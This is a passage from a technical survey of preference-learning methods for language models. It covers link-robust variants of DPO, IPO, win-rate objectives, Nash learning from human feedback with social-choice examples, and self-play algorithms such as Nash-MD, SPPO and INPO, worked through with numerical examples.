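| PoP-DPO, paired with margin −1 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 2.13 |

The DPO loss averages 0.64 over three terms, and the PoP-DPO loss averages 0.58 over nine. The network computes each margin only once, so the extra terms add little computation.

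In this example, six of the nine sums are positive. If the middle margin rises from 0.5 to 1.5, eight of the nine are positive, even though the policy still ranks the two responses correctly in only two of three comparisons. The ranking objective therefore depends on the size of one gap relative to another, which is the information needed to recover the spacing of the rewards.

Using the logistic loss removes part of this advantage. With unlimited data, the PoP-DPO loss for any two comparisons and the DPO loss are both lowest when each index equals the log-odds of its preference probability. If every prompt had only two possible responses, a fully flexible policy could reach these values, and both methods would produce the same wrong spacing under a non-logistic link. With more responses, the log-odds generally don't add up across triples, so no policy can match them all, and the two losses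 lead to different compromises.

PoP-DPO also needs the symmetry between the two responses. If annotators favor the response on the left and the data record each response's position, an unknown link can account for this bias as long as y always denotes the left response. The version of RSPO that compares labels of 1 with labels of 0 still applies, but writing every comparison with the chosen response first would discard the position information.

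### Guarantees for the three learners

All three guarantees require realizability and data from which the indexes can be identified up to scale. For PSPO, Kallus proves consistency, meaning that the calibrated policy converges to π* as the number of comparisons grows. He gives no convergence rate, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many comparisons are enough.

The rates for OSPO and RSPO also require a link whose slope stays above some positive number over the relevant range. A link that gives 73% for gaps of both 1 and 2 fails this condition. The reading-order link narrowly meets it, with a slope at zero of 0.01, compared with 1 for the logistic link that remains when the reading bonus is removed. With a slope this small, comparisons between responses of similar quality carry very little information, whatever the method.

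For a policy class of limited complexity, the error bounds of both OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons cut them in half. The bounds differ for richer classes. In one case Kallus works out, OSPO's bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. These are upper limits on the error, so RSPO may do much better in practice.

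OSPO is named for a property of its objective, which is that small errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy. An error of 0.1, for example, contributes about 0.01. This contribution is negligible only if the link is smooth enough and the regression exploits that smoothness by fitting a short curve around each point. If the developer can assume only that the link has no sudden jumps in value, plain kernel regression contributes an error of order n^(−1/3), which can dominate the bound for simple policy classes.

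The theorems apply to procedures that optimize their objectives exactly, but a neural network is trained by gradient steps and may stop far from the optimum. The RSPO theorem also covers the count of correctly ranked pairs, while Kallus's experiments use PoP-DPO. He cites known results that connect the two. If the logistic loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, the policy error is at most of order ε^(1/4), so an excess loss of 0.0001 allows an error of order 0.1.

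Those results compare the loss with that of the best scoring function of any kind. Under a non-logistic link, the best function is generally not the index of any policy, so the excess loss doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. The connection is therefore weakest when the assumed link is wrong, which is the situation SPO is meant to handle.

### Experiments with a known reward

Kallus tested the methods with simulated annotators so he could change the link while keeping the reward fixed. In the synthetic experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers, and the policy chose among ten actions. A randomly generated network defined the reward, and the trained policies had the same architecture, so realizability held by design. He ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 1,000 comparisons in each run.

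The simulated link was 0.5 σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5 σ(4(u + s)). The shift s ranged from 0, which makes the link logistic, to 1.5, which gives the reading-order link. He then compared average rewards at a KL budget of 0.2.

The language-model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on UltraFeedback responses. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate reward model scored them. Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and generated labels with a similar link, without the factor of 4. The KL budget was 0.5, and each result is an average over four repetitions.

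| Method | Synthetic experiment | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Good with a logistic link, worse as the shift grows | Similar to the others with a logistic link, worse as the shift grows |
| PSPO | Lower reward than OSPO, but nearly constant across shifts | More robust than DPO, but noisy |
| OSPO | Highest reward at every shift | More robust than DPO, but noisy |
| RSPO, as PoP-DPO | Some robustness at small shifts, then worse | The most stable of the three SPO methods |

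In the synthetic experiment, OSPO did best even when the link was logistic, as DPO assumes. PoP-DPO's performance declined at larger shifts, as one would expect from its logistic loss.

The ranking of the learners changed with Qwen3, where the more elaborate training procedures of PSPO and OSPO became unstable. Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the estimated links of both methods to keep their gradients from vanishing. The results favor PoP-DPO for ease of training and OSPO for accuracy when optimization is easy.

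Kallus says that the Qwen3 results should be read qualitatively, and the details support his caution. Each run had 100 batches of four comparisons, so the gradient steps used at most 400 of the 5,000 labels. PSPO fitted its link to the whole dataset, but only once every 50 gradient steps. He evaluated each policy on 64 prompts from the same set as the training prompts. Each prompt had only one labeled pair, so evidence about the link's shape had to come from how the network treated similar prompts.

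The link was also closer to logistic than in the synthetic experiment. With a logistic link, the log-odds double when the gap goes from 1 to 2. At a shift of 1.5, they grow by a factor of 2.2 here, compared with 11.5 for the synthetic link. The reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment tests robustness to the link but not whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

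### Using only the majority

SPO assumes the same link applies to every comparison. Manski's max-score estimator needs only the weaker condition that most annotators choose the better response in each comparison, and the size of that majority can vary from prompt to prompt for any reason. For a language model, the estimator would choose the policy whose index has the correct sign for the most labels.

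Without an assumed link function, the data determine only which response is better, not by how much. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, a policy that favors the better one by 51 to 49 scores as well as one that favors it by 99 to 1. With a linear index, knowing which response is better still determines the weights up to scale, because changing their ratios reverses some comparisons. A neural network, however, can widen some gaps between responses and narrow others without reversing any comparison.

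Even in the linear case, the estimator's error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the rank-based estimator that inspired RSPO. A smoothed version converges faster if the link is smooth, and gradient methods can optimize it, although Kallus warns that its objective may be very rough. Smoothing the count of correct signs with the logistic loss instead gives the DPO loss.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) apply a related idea to annotators with different preferences. They replace the cross-entropy loss with a binary classification loss when combining the annotators' choices, and prove that the estimate converges to the right ordering under what they call mild assumptions. In simulations with artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%, and the angular error of the estimate fell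 by nearly 35%.

Those assumptions have to exclude some populations. In the earlier example, A won 51.7% of comparisons although its average reward was 0.5 lower than B's. A method that follows the majority would favor A even more strongly than a Bradley-Terry fit would.

### Learning from the sign of a policy comparison

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, also assume a reward with an unknown link, but their method collects new comparisons throughout training. They developed it for general reinforcement learning, including robot control, where an annotator compares two trajectories, or sequences of actions and their results. In each update, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters a small distance μ in a random direction v, and annotators compare trajectories from the original policy with those from the shifted one. The algorithm then moves the parameters along v if the majority prefers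 the shifted policy, and in the opposite direction otherwise.

This works without a link function because it doesn't use the size of the majority, which a developer could convert into a reward difference only by knowing the link. For a small shift, the shifted policy has a higher average reward roughly when v forms an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient of the average reward. A small step along v then raises the average reward, and if the angle is more than 90 degrees, a small step in the opposite direction raises it.

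Most annotators may not prefer the policy with the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 0 in 60% of attempts and 20 in the rest. The second averages 8 but loses about 60% of comparisons between single trajectories under a logistic link. The theory therefore lets annotators compare batches of trajectories, so that luck averages out, and includes an error term for policies that they still can't tell apart. The shift μ must also be large enough for annotators to detect the difference, but small enough that the comparison still reflects the local slope.

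Zhang and Ying prove that the average gradient shrinks toward zero, up to the remaining error from indistinguishable policies. The policy thus approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy overall. With T updates and N batches per update, the bound has the form

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/( √(Φ'(0)) · N^(1/4) ) + √ε )

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters, H is the length of a trajectory, Φ'(0) is the slope of the link at zero and ε measures how well annotators can distinguish policies. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many batches per update. For a network with 8 billion parameters, √d is about 89,000, so the guarantee would say little about a full language model.

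They trained small networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The simulated annotators followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the preference probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, uses the same random shifts but converts preferences into reward differences with an assumed logistic link. The table shows the average reward of the final policies.

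| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumption about the link function was correct. When the assumption was wrong, ZPG's average fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on both. On Hopper with the linear link, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap slightly.

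Online DPO and PPO did much worse than both methods even under the logistic link, so the wrong link explains only a small part of their poor results. The experiments used one pair of trajectories per update instead of the batches the theory assumes. Zhang and Ying attribute the good results to the nearly deterministic simulations, in which a single trajectory is a fair measure of a policy. The experiments did not include language models, which sample their responses at random.

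### One reward and one link

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says the Bradley-Terry model makes two key assumptions that fail in practice: that preferences depend only on reward differences, and that they are transitive. SPO also makes both assumptions, and it has to use the same estimated link function for every prompt.

Leaving the link unknown can sometimes compensate for differences between annotators. In the earlier population, half the annotators cared only about accuracy and half only about tone. Together they preferred A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. SPO would infer that the reward gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, and that a gap twice as large corresponds to a 95% preference. This is correct for the average reward, whose gaps are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

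Estimating the link function can't help when the majority prefers the response with the lower average reward, because any increasing link that treats the two responses symmetrically ranks the majority's choice higher. The developer also can't detect the problem by estimating how much annotators differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no consistent M-estimator (a method that minimizes an average loss over the data) can generally recover the variance of reward differences across annotators from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

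Using a single link causes errors when annotators are more careful on some prompts than on others. Suppose they follow a logistic link, except that they click at random on 10% of medical comparisons. A medical response with a reward advantage of 3 is then preferred 91% of the time, which on arithmetic corresponds to an advantage of only 2.3. If most of the data are about arithmetic, SPO will underestimate the medical gap. Similarly, if annotators are twice as decisive about arithmetic for reasons unrelated to quality, SPO treats those gaps as twice as large and uses too much of the shared KL budget on arithmetic.

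An estimated link also can't fit the earlier example of the essay, its misspelled copy and the poem, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

Cycles are the most serious failure, because removing the logistic link can make the result worse. Suppose again that 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, which leaves the policy at the reference. Under PSPO, a strict ranking has a lower loss than a tie. If the ranking is A, B, C, the best increasing link predicts 57.7% for every positive reward gap, with an average loss of 0.681, compared with 0.693 for a three-way tie. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B fit equally well, so PSPO would pick one of the three arbitrarily, and the calibration step would use the KL budget to move the policy toward that ranking's top response.

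OSPO can fit the same data perfectly. Since its link doesn't have to increase, it can rank the responses A, B, C and predict 73% for the two smaller gaps and 27% for the gap between A and C. Checking the sign of the index doesn't help, because the correlation between the index and the labels is zero here. A plot of the estimated link would reveal the problem, since a curve that rises and then falls contradicts the assumption that people are more likely to choose a response when its reward is higher.

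## Win rates and Nash equilibria as goals for training

Without assuming a reward, a developer can train a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against a fixed opponent, or look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. These goals can favor different responses.

Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

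| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

A has the highest win rate against an opponent that produces all three responses equally often. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives the same order, with A's reward 0.14 above C's and B's 0.55 below C's. The two orders must agree because such a fit ranks responses by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. However, the fit predicts that 53% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 30% do.

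### ΨPO and unanimous labels

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state a general goal called Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO). For a single prompt, it is

maximize over π:  E Ψ( P(y ≻ y') ) − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ),  with y drawn from π and y' from μ

The opponent μ is the policy that generated the responses in the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) equals r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

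Log-odds give great weight to near-unanimous preferences. Raising a preference probability from 98% to 99% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. When every annotator prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and an infinite reward gap outweighs a KL penalty of any strength β. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so the optimal policy never produces y'.

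The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, three labels will all favor it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. In one experiment, Azar and colleagues used three responses and one label per pair, with A chosen over B and C, and B over C. DPO converged to always producing A at every penalty strength they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins toward zero, which matters when a dataset is small and most responses appear only once.

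They argue that two-stage RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, although stopping training early can lessen the problem.

### The squared loss of IPO

To fix this, Azar and colleagues set Ψ(q) = q, which makes the goal the ordinary win rate against μ minus the KL penalty. They call this method identity preference optimization (IPO). A win rate can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels can no longer overwhelm the penalty.

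Write P(y ≻ μ) for the win rate of response y against μ, and h_π(y, y') for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')).

Line 1, the best policy, which is the RLHF solution with the win rate as the reward:
π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ)/β )

Line 2, the difference between two responses:
h_π*(y, y') = ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ) )/β

Line 3, a squared loss that is zero when line 2 holds for every pair:
E ( h_π(y, y') − ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ) )/β )²

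Line 4, the same loss with an observed label z, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise:
E ( h_π(y, y') − z/β )²

Line 5, the loss when each comparison enters line 4 once in each order:
L_IPO(π) = E ( h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )²

Line 4 avoids estimating win rates, but the substitution needs justification because the average label for a pair is P(y ≻ y'), not the difference between two win rates. Let g(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h_π(y, y') = g(y) − g(y'). Expanding the squares gives lines 3 and 4 the same h_π² term, so the only policy-dependent terms that could differ are the products of h_π and its target. If y and y' are independent draws from μ, both products average E[g(y)(2P(y ≻ μ) − 1)]/β, because μ's win rate against itself is 1/2. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

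For line 5, the chosen response contributes (h − 1/β)² in one order and h² in the other. Half their sum equals (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

IPO therefore moves each gap toward a fixed target instead of widening it forever. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous labels, the best policy produces the preferred response with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. If only 73% of the labels favor that response, the conflicting labels partly cancel, and the probability at β = 0.1 is 91%, compared with 99.995% for DPO. However, the same β sets different penalty strengths in the two methods, because DPO measures rewards in log-odds and IPO measures them in win rates.

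### What IPO leaves unresolved

In the cycle, IPO with β = 0.1 and uniform μ and π_ref assigns probabilities of 52%, 10% and 38% to A, B and C. IPO can express a goal for cyclic preferences, but that goal still ranks responses by a single number, their average win rate. DPO gives the same order when the counts are equal and the reference policy is uniform.

One of Azar and colleagues' examples appears to contradict this. Three of its four responses form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks the fourth response, while DPO picks one of the other three, which wins one of its comparisons 99% of the time. But the fourth response has an average win rate of 69%, compared with 50% for DPO's pick, so if each pair is compared equally often, the DPO loss is also lowest when the fourth ranks first. The reported difference presumably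 comes from how pairs were sampled or from incomplete training. None of their experiments used a language model.

The order also depends on the opponent's mix of responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the reference policy and the distribution from which the compared responses are sampled. In the cycle, A has a higher win rate than C only if B makes up more than 2/7 of the opponent's responses. Under a uniform opponent, B's share is 1/3, which is slightly more. If half the opponent's responses were A and a quarter each were B and C, C's win rate would be 57.5% and A's would be 55%.

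As with DPO, a policy can reach its IPO target and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response if the reference policy favors that response strongly enough. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin 1/(2β) has to outweigh the reference policy's bias. At β = 0.1, the margin is too small if the reference policy makes the rejected response more than about 150 times as likely as the preferred one.

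### Is win rate the right measure?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a policy that preference data can support without further assumptions. They require the score to rise with the preference probability when the policy and its opponent each have only one response. They also require the score of any mixture of prompts, policy responses or opponent responses to be the average of the scores of its parts. The only measures that satisfy these conditions have the form E h(P(y ≻ y')), where h is strictly increasing.

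The averaging condition rules out any credit for variety, since a policy that alternates between two answers must get the average of their scores. The measure also uses only the pooled preference probability, so it can't show whether the same group of people loses every time.

The choice of h remains open, and it can change which response scores highest. Against a uniform opponent, A scores highest in the cycle when h(q) = q. When h(q) = log q, C scores highest, with −0.655 to A's −0.667, because the logarithm heavily penalizes A for winning only 30% of comparisons with C. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, an unrestricted policy that always produces the highest-reward response is best for every h and every opponent, so the choice of h matters only when the model is false or the policy is restricted.

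Zhang and Ranganath classify RLHF and Nash learning, but not DPO and IPO, as methods that optimize a win rate. A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, because the policy may rank the responses in the recorded pairs better while moving probability to poor responses outside those pairs. Zhang and Ranganath also report that methods that optimize win rates directly do worse in practice than the theory suggests, because their objectives are hard to optimize. How well the optimization succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of goal did.

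### The two-player game

A Nash policy doesn't depend on a developer's choice of opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define a game in which two policies each write a response to the same prompt and a randomly drawn annotator picks one. The first policy's payoff is P(π ≻ π'), its probability of winning, and the second's is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The goal is the policy with the best result against its worst opponent:

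π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. Since both players have the same options, the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent is exactly one half.

In the cycle, no single response achieves this. A policy that always produces A loses 70% of its comparisons with one that always produces C. Suppose instead that a policy produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always produces A, the policy gains a net 0.4 whenever it produces C (0.7 − 0.3) and loses a net 0.8 whenever it produces B. It breaks even if 0.4c = 0.8b. Breaking even against B requires 0.8a = 0.2c, and against C it requires 0.2b = 0.4a. The only solution is a = 1/7, b = 2/7 and c = 4/7. The win rate against A is then (0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and C.

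C is now the most likely response and A the least likely, although A ranked first against a uniform opponent. Each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so A's large margin over B raises the probability of C. The policy must produce C more often to win at least half the time against an opponent that produces A. If 70% of annotators preferred A to B instead of 90%, the Nash policy would produce A 20% of the time. Increasing that share from 70% to 90% lowers A's probability to 14%, even though it raises A's average win rate from 50% to 57%.

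Germain Kreweras introduced this solution in the 1960s as a voting rule that selects a lottery over candidates, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory of these maximal lotteries in the 1980s. Halpern and colleagues note that researchers studying dueling bandits later rediscovered it as the von Neumann winner. In these problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which one won.

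To play the game, a developer needs a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Munos and colleagues argue that such a model depends less on the data distribution than a reward model does. With enough data, it learns each preference probability separately, so collecting fewer comparisons of A with C would not change its estimate of how often people prefer A to B. With limited data or a limited network, its accuracy still depends on which pairs are common in the data.

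### Adding a KL penalty to the game

Munos and colleagues also define a regularized game, in which each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + β KL( π' ‖ π_ref )

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, a player faces the same problem as in IPO, with the opponent in place of μ. At equilibrium the policy is its own best opponent, so it must satisfy

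π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/β )

The policy now appears on both sides, so the equation no longer gives the solution directly. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C in the cycle, with a uniform reference policy.

| Penalty | IPO against a uniform opponent | Regularized Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 36%, 30%, 34% | 35%, 30%, 35% |
| β = 0.1 | 52%, 10%, 38% | 28%, 20%, 52% |
| β close to 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 14%, 29%, 57% |

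A strong penalty keeps the Nash policy close to uniform, so its opponent is nearly the same as IPO's, and A stays slightly ahead. C overtakes A when β falls below about 0.67. The penalty also weakens the Nash guarantee. At β = 0.1, a policy that always produces C beats the regularized Nash policy 54% of the time, though it incurs a larger KL penalty.

### Majorities and minorities

In social choice theory, a response that beats every other by a majority is called the Condorcet winner. When one exists, the unregularized Nash policy always produces it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, consider this a main advantage over RLHF. They simulated people choosing a favorite color, with the same rankings as in the earlier Borda example. 60% rank blue first, then red, then green, and 40% rank red first, then green, then blue. When they trained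 Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated comparisons, the RLHF model answered red, the Borda winner, almost every time, while a model trained with a self-play method that approximates the Nash policy answered blue. When they removed green from the data, the RLHF model switched to blue.

But blue is the last choice of 40% of this population, and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those preferred by a narrower majority, which its critics see as a bias toward bland answers. The distortion results showed that the Nash policy has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, but a guarantee on the average doesn't prevent a minority from getting nothing. If 51% of annotators prefer one response to all others, the other 49% have no influence on the policy.

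*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies which payoffs Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) preserve the majority property when no pair of responses is exactly tied. The Nash policy always produces the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(½) for every p > ½ and Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) for every p < ½. A preference model with inaccurate probabilities can therefore still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it identifies every majority correctly.

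When there is no Condorcet winner, it is natural to require the policy to produce only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. For a continuous Ψ, this also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), which both probabilities and log-odds satisfy. The payoff still affects the mixture within the Smith set; in the cycle, using log-odds raises C's probability from 57% to 64%.

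Shi, Liu and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff can in general make the unique Nash policy match a chosen target distribution, even under the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who wants the policy to reproduce a 73–27 split among annotators needs a different kind of goal. When there are only two responses, the unregularized Nash policy always produces the one that 73% prefer.

### Copies of a response

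Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so a goal that counts each wording as a separate competitor can reward or penalize repetition. In the cycle, adding an exact copy of A lowers A's average win rate to 55% and raises C's to 57.5%, which is then the highest. Adding a copy of B instead raises A's win rate to 65%. The Nash policy stays the same in both cases, except that it splits the copied response's probability between the two identical texts.

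This guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies, which are more common. Halpern and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily close copy can change the lottery. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer D to E, so the Nash policy always produces D. A light edit of E might win over a few annotators, so that 50.1% prefer it to D and 50.1% prefer it to the original E. The Nash policy would then always produce the edited version. A KL penalty would make this change less abrupt.

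A developer can also reduce the effect of near-copies while still fitting a reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss, due to Procaccia and colleagues, that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. With this loss, adding a near-copy barely changes the fitted rewards if preferences vary smoothly with the responses. The developer has to choose a numerical measure of similarity between responses to use it.

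### Whether mixing is desirable

To defend mixing responses, Munos and colleagues describe a population of three groups, each of which cares about only one pair of the three possible responses. One group prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. If the groups are equally large, the Nash policy produces each response a third of the time. A slight change in the groups' sizes changes these probabilities slightly, whereas a policy that only maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward switches to producing a single response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed this contrast in Gemma when preferences among three colors formed a cycle. The self-play method produced each color about 33% of the time, while RLHF always produced the same one.

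The contrast depends on a weak KL penalty. If the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, RLHF with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy also produces a nearly even split, giving the three responses probabilities of 37%, 30% and 33%.

The Nash policy doesn't represent groups of annotators in proportion to their size either. Suppose 35% of annotators rank the responses A > B > C, 20% rank them B > C > A, and 45% rank them C > A > B. The majorities again form a cycle, with 80% preferring A to B, 55% preferring B to C, and 65% preferring C to A. The Nash policy produces A only 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, although 35% of annotators rank A first and 20% rank B first.

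In the original cycle, the Nash policy produces B twice as often as A, even though 90% of annotators prefer A to B. The policy includes B because B beats C, which protects it against an opponent that answers with C. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually receives one answer, with no opposing answer to compare it with. Variety across repeated use is harder to defend when one of the answers is wrong than in creative work, where Halpern and colleagues suggest it can be particularly valuable.

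### Values or pooled groups

A cycle can come from pooling groups that each have consistent preferences, as in the population of 35%, 20% and 45%, or from individuals whose own preferences are cyclic. In the first case, a developer who can identify the groups could give each one its preferred answer instead of mixing the answers for everyone. Halpern and colleagues review methods that fit a reward to each group or user from a small number of comparisons. They also cite the concern that personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

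Another approach they describe fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the pooled preference probabilities. It could reproduce the population of 35%, 20% and 45%, but not the original cycle of 90%, 60% and 70%, because those shares add up to 220% and any mixture of consistent rankings gives at most 200%. If each annotator makes a fixed choice on every pair, at least 20% of them must have chosen in a circle, through either intransitive preferences or mistakes.

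## Algorithms for general preferences and their results

When there are only three possible responses, simple algebra is enough to find the Nash policy, which no opponent beats more than half the time. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers use self-play to approach the Nash policy. The model generates responses, which are compared with others from the same model or a closely related one, and training makes the winning responses more likely. The algorithms differ in the opponent they use, the feedback they need and whether the final model comes close to the Nash policy.

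### Self-play with multiplicative weights

The basic rule multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy, π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

Here η is the step size. In the earlier cycle, 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If the policy starts uniform and η = 1, the first step gives A, B and C probabilities of 35.5%, 30.1% and 34.4%. A gains the most because it has the highest average win rate. As A becomes more common, C wins more often, and as C becomes more common, B wins more often. The policy therefore keeps moving around the cycle.

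It never gets closer to the Nash policy, which produces the three responses with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Every policy ties with the Nash policy in this cycle, so one step changes KL(π* ‖ π_t), the divergence between the Nash policy π* and the current one, by

log E exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) − η/2,  with y drawn from π_t

This change is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and a policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2. In the first step, the divergence rises from 0.143 to 0.145.

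The average of all the policies does approach the Nash policy. Suppose a developer keeps all T policies and picks one at random to write each answer. With the best step size, the win rate of any response y against this mixture is at most

1/2 + √( log(1/π_1(y)) / (2T) )

If three responses start out equally likely, the limit is 57.4% after 100 rounds and 50.7% after 10,000. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire connected this kind of learning rule to game theory in the 1990s.

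Averaging is impractical for language models because the developer would have to store the model from every round. The number of rounds is also a problem. If a response has 100 tokens and the starting model gives each token a probability of one half, limiting that response's win rate to 55% takes about 14,000 rounds according to the formula.

### Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO

A KL penalty can stop the policy from circling, because it pulls the policy back toward the reference at every step. With a penalty of strength β, the update becomes

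log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ opponent) + constant

Three well-known algorithms use versions of this formula.

| Method | KL penalty | Opponent | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Yes | A mixture of the current and reference policies | Preference probabilities from a preference model |
| SPPO | No (β = 0) | The current policy | An estimated win rate for each sampled response |
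| INPO | Yes | The current policy | Which of two responses wins |

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD with the Nash goal for language models. MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which all these updates belong. The opponent in Nash-MD is proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ) π_ref^(ηβ). If the current policy π_t makes one response 1,000 times as likely as another, the reference policy π_ref makes them equally likely, and ηβ = 0.125, then the opponent makes the first response about 420 times as likely as the second.

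For a neural network, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The model writes a response y, the opponent writes y', and training moves the parameters in the direction

∇log π(y|x) · [ P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

This raises the probability of y if y beats y' by more than the penalty. Sampling exactly from the mixture is infeasible for a language model, so the implementation samples from an approximation.

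Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, uses multiplicative weights without a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of the basic rule gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t, where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Wu, Sun and colleagues approximate log Z_t by η/2 and train the policy with a squared loss:

L_SPPO(π) = E ( log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − η ( P̂(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2 ) )²

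To estimate the win rate P̂, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares each with the others. If η = 1 and a response wins 70% of its comparisons, its log-probability should rise by 0.2, which makes it 22% more likely. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses, and eight responses already form 28 pairs.

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) avoids estimating win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, subtract the update for one response from the update for another, which removes the constant. For two responses y and y', define

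h_t(y, y') = log( π(y)/π(y') ) − ηβ log( π_ref(y)/π_ref(y') ) − (1 − ηβ) log( π_t(y)/π_t(y') )

For the ideal next policy, h_t equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates. As in the derivation of IPO, a label for the pair can replace this difference if both responses are independent draws from the opponent, which here is the current policy. The loss is then

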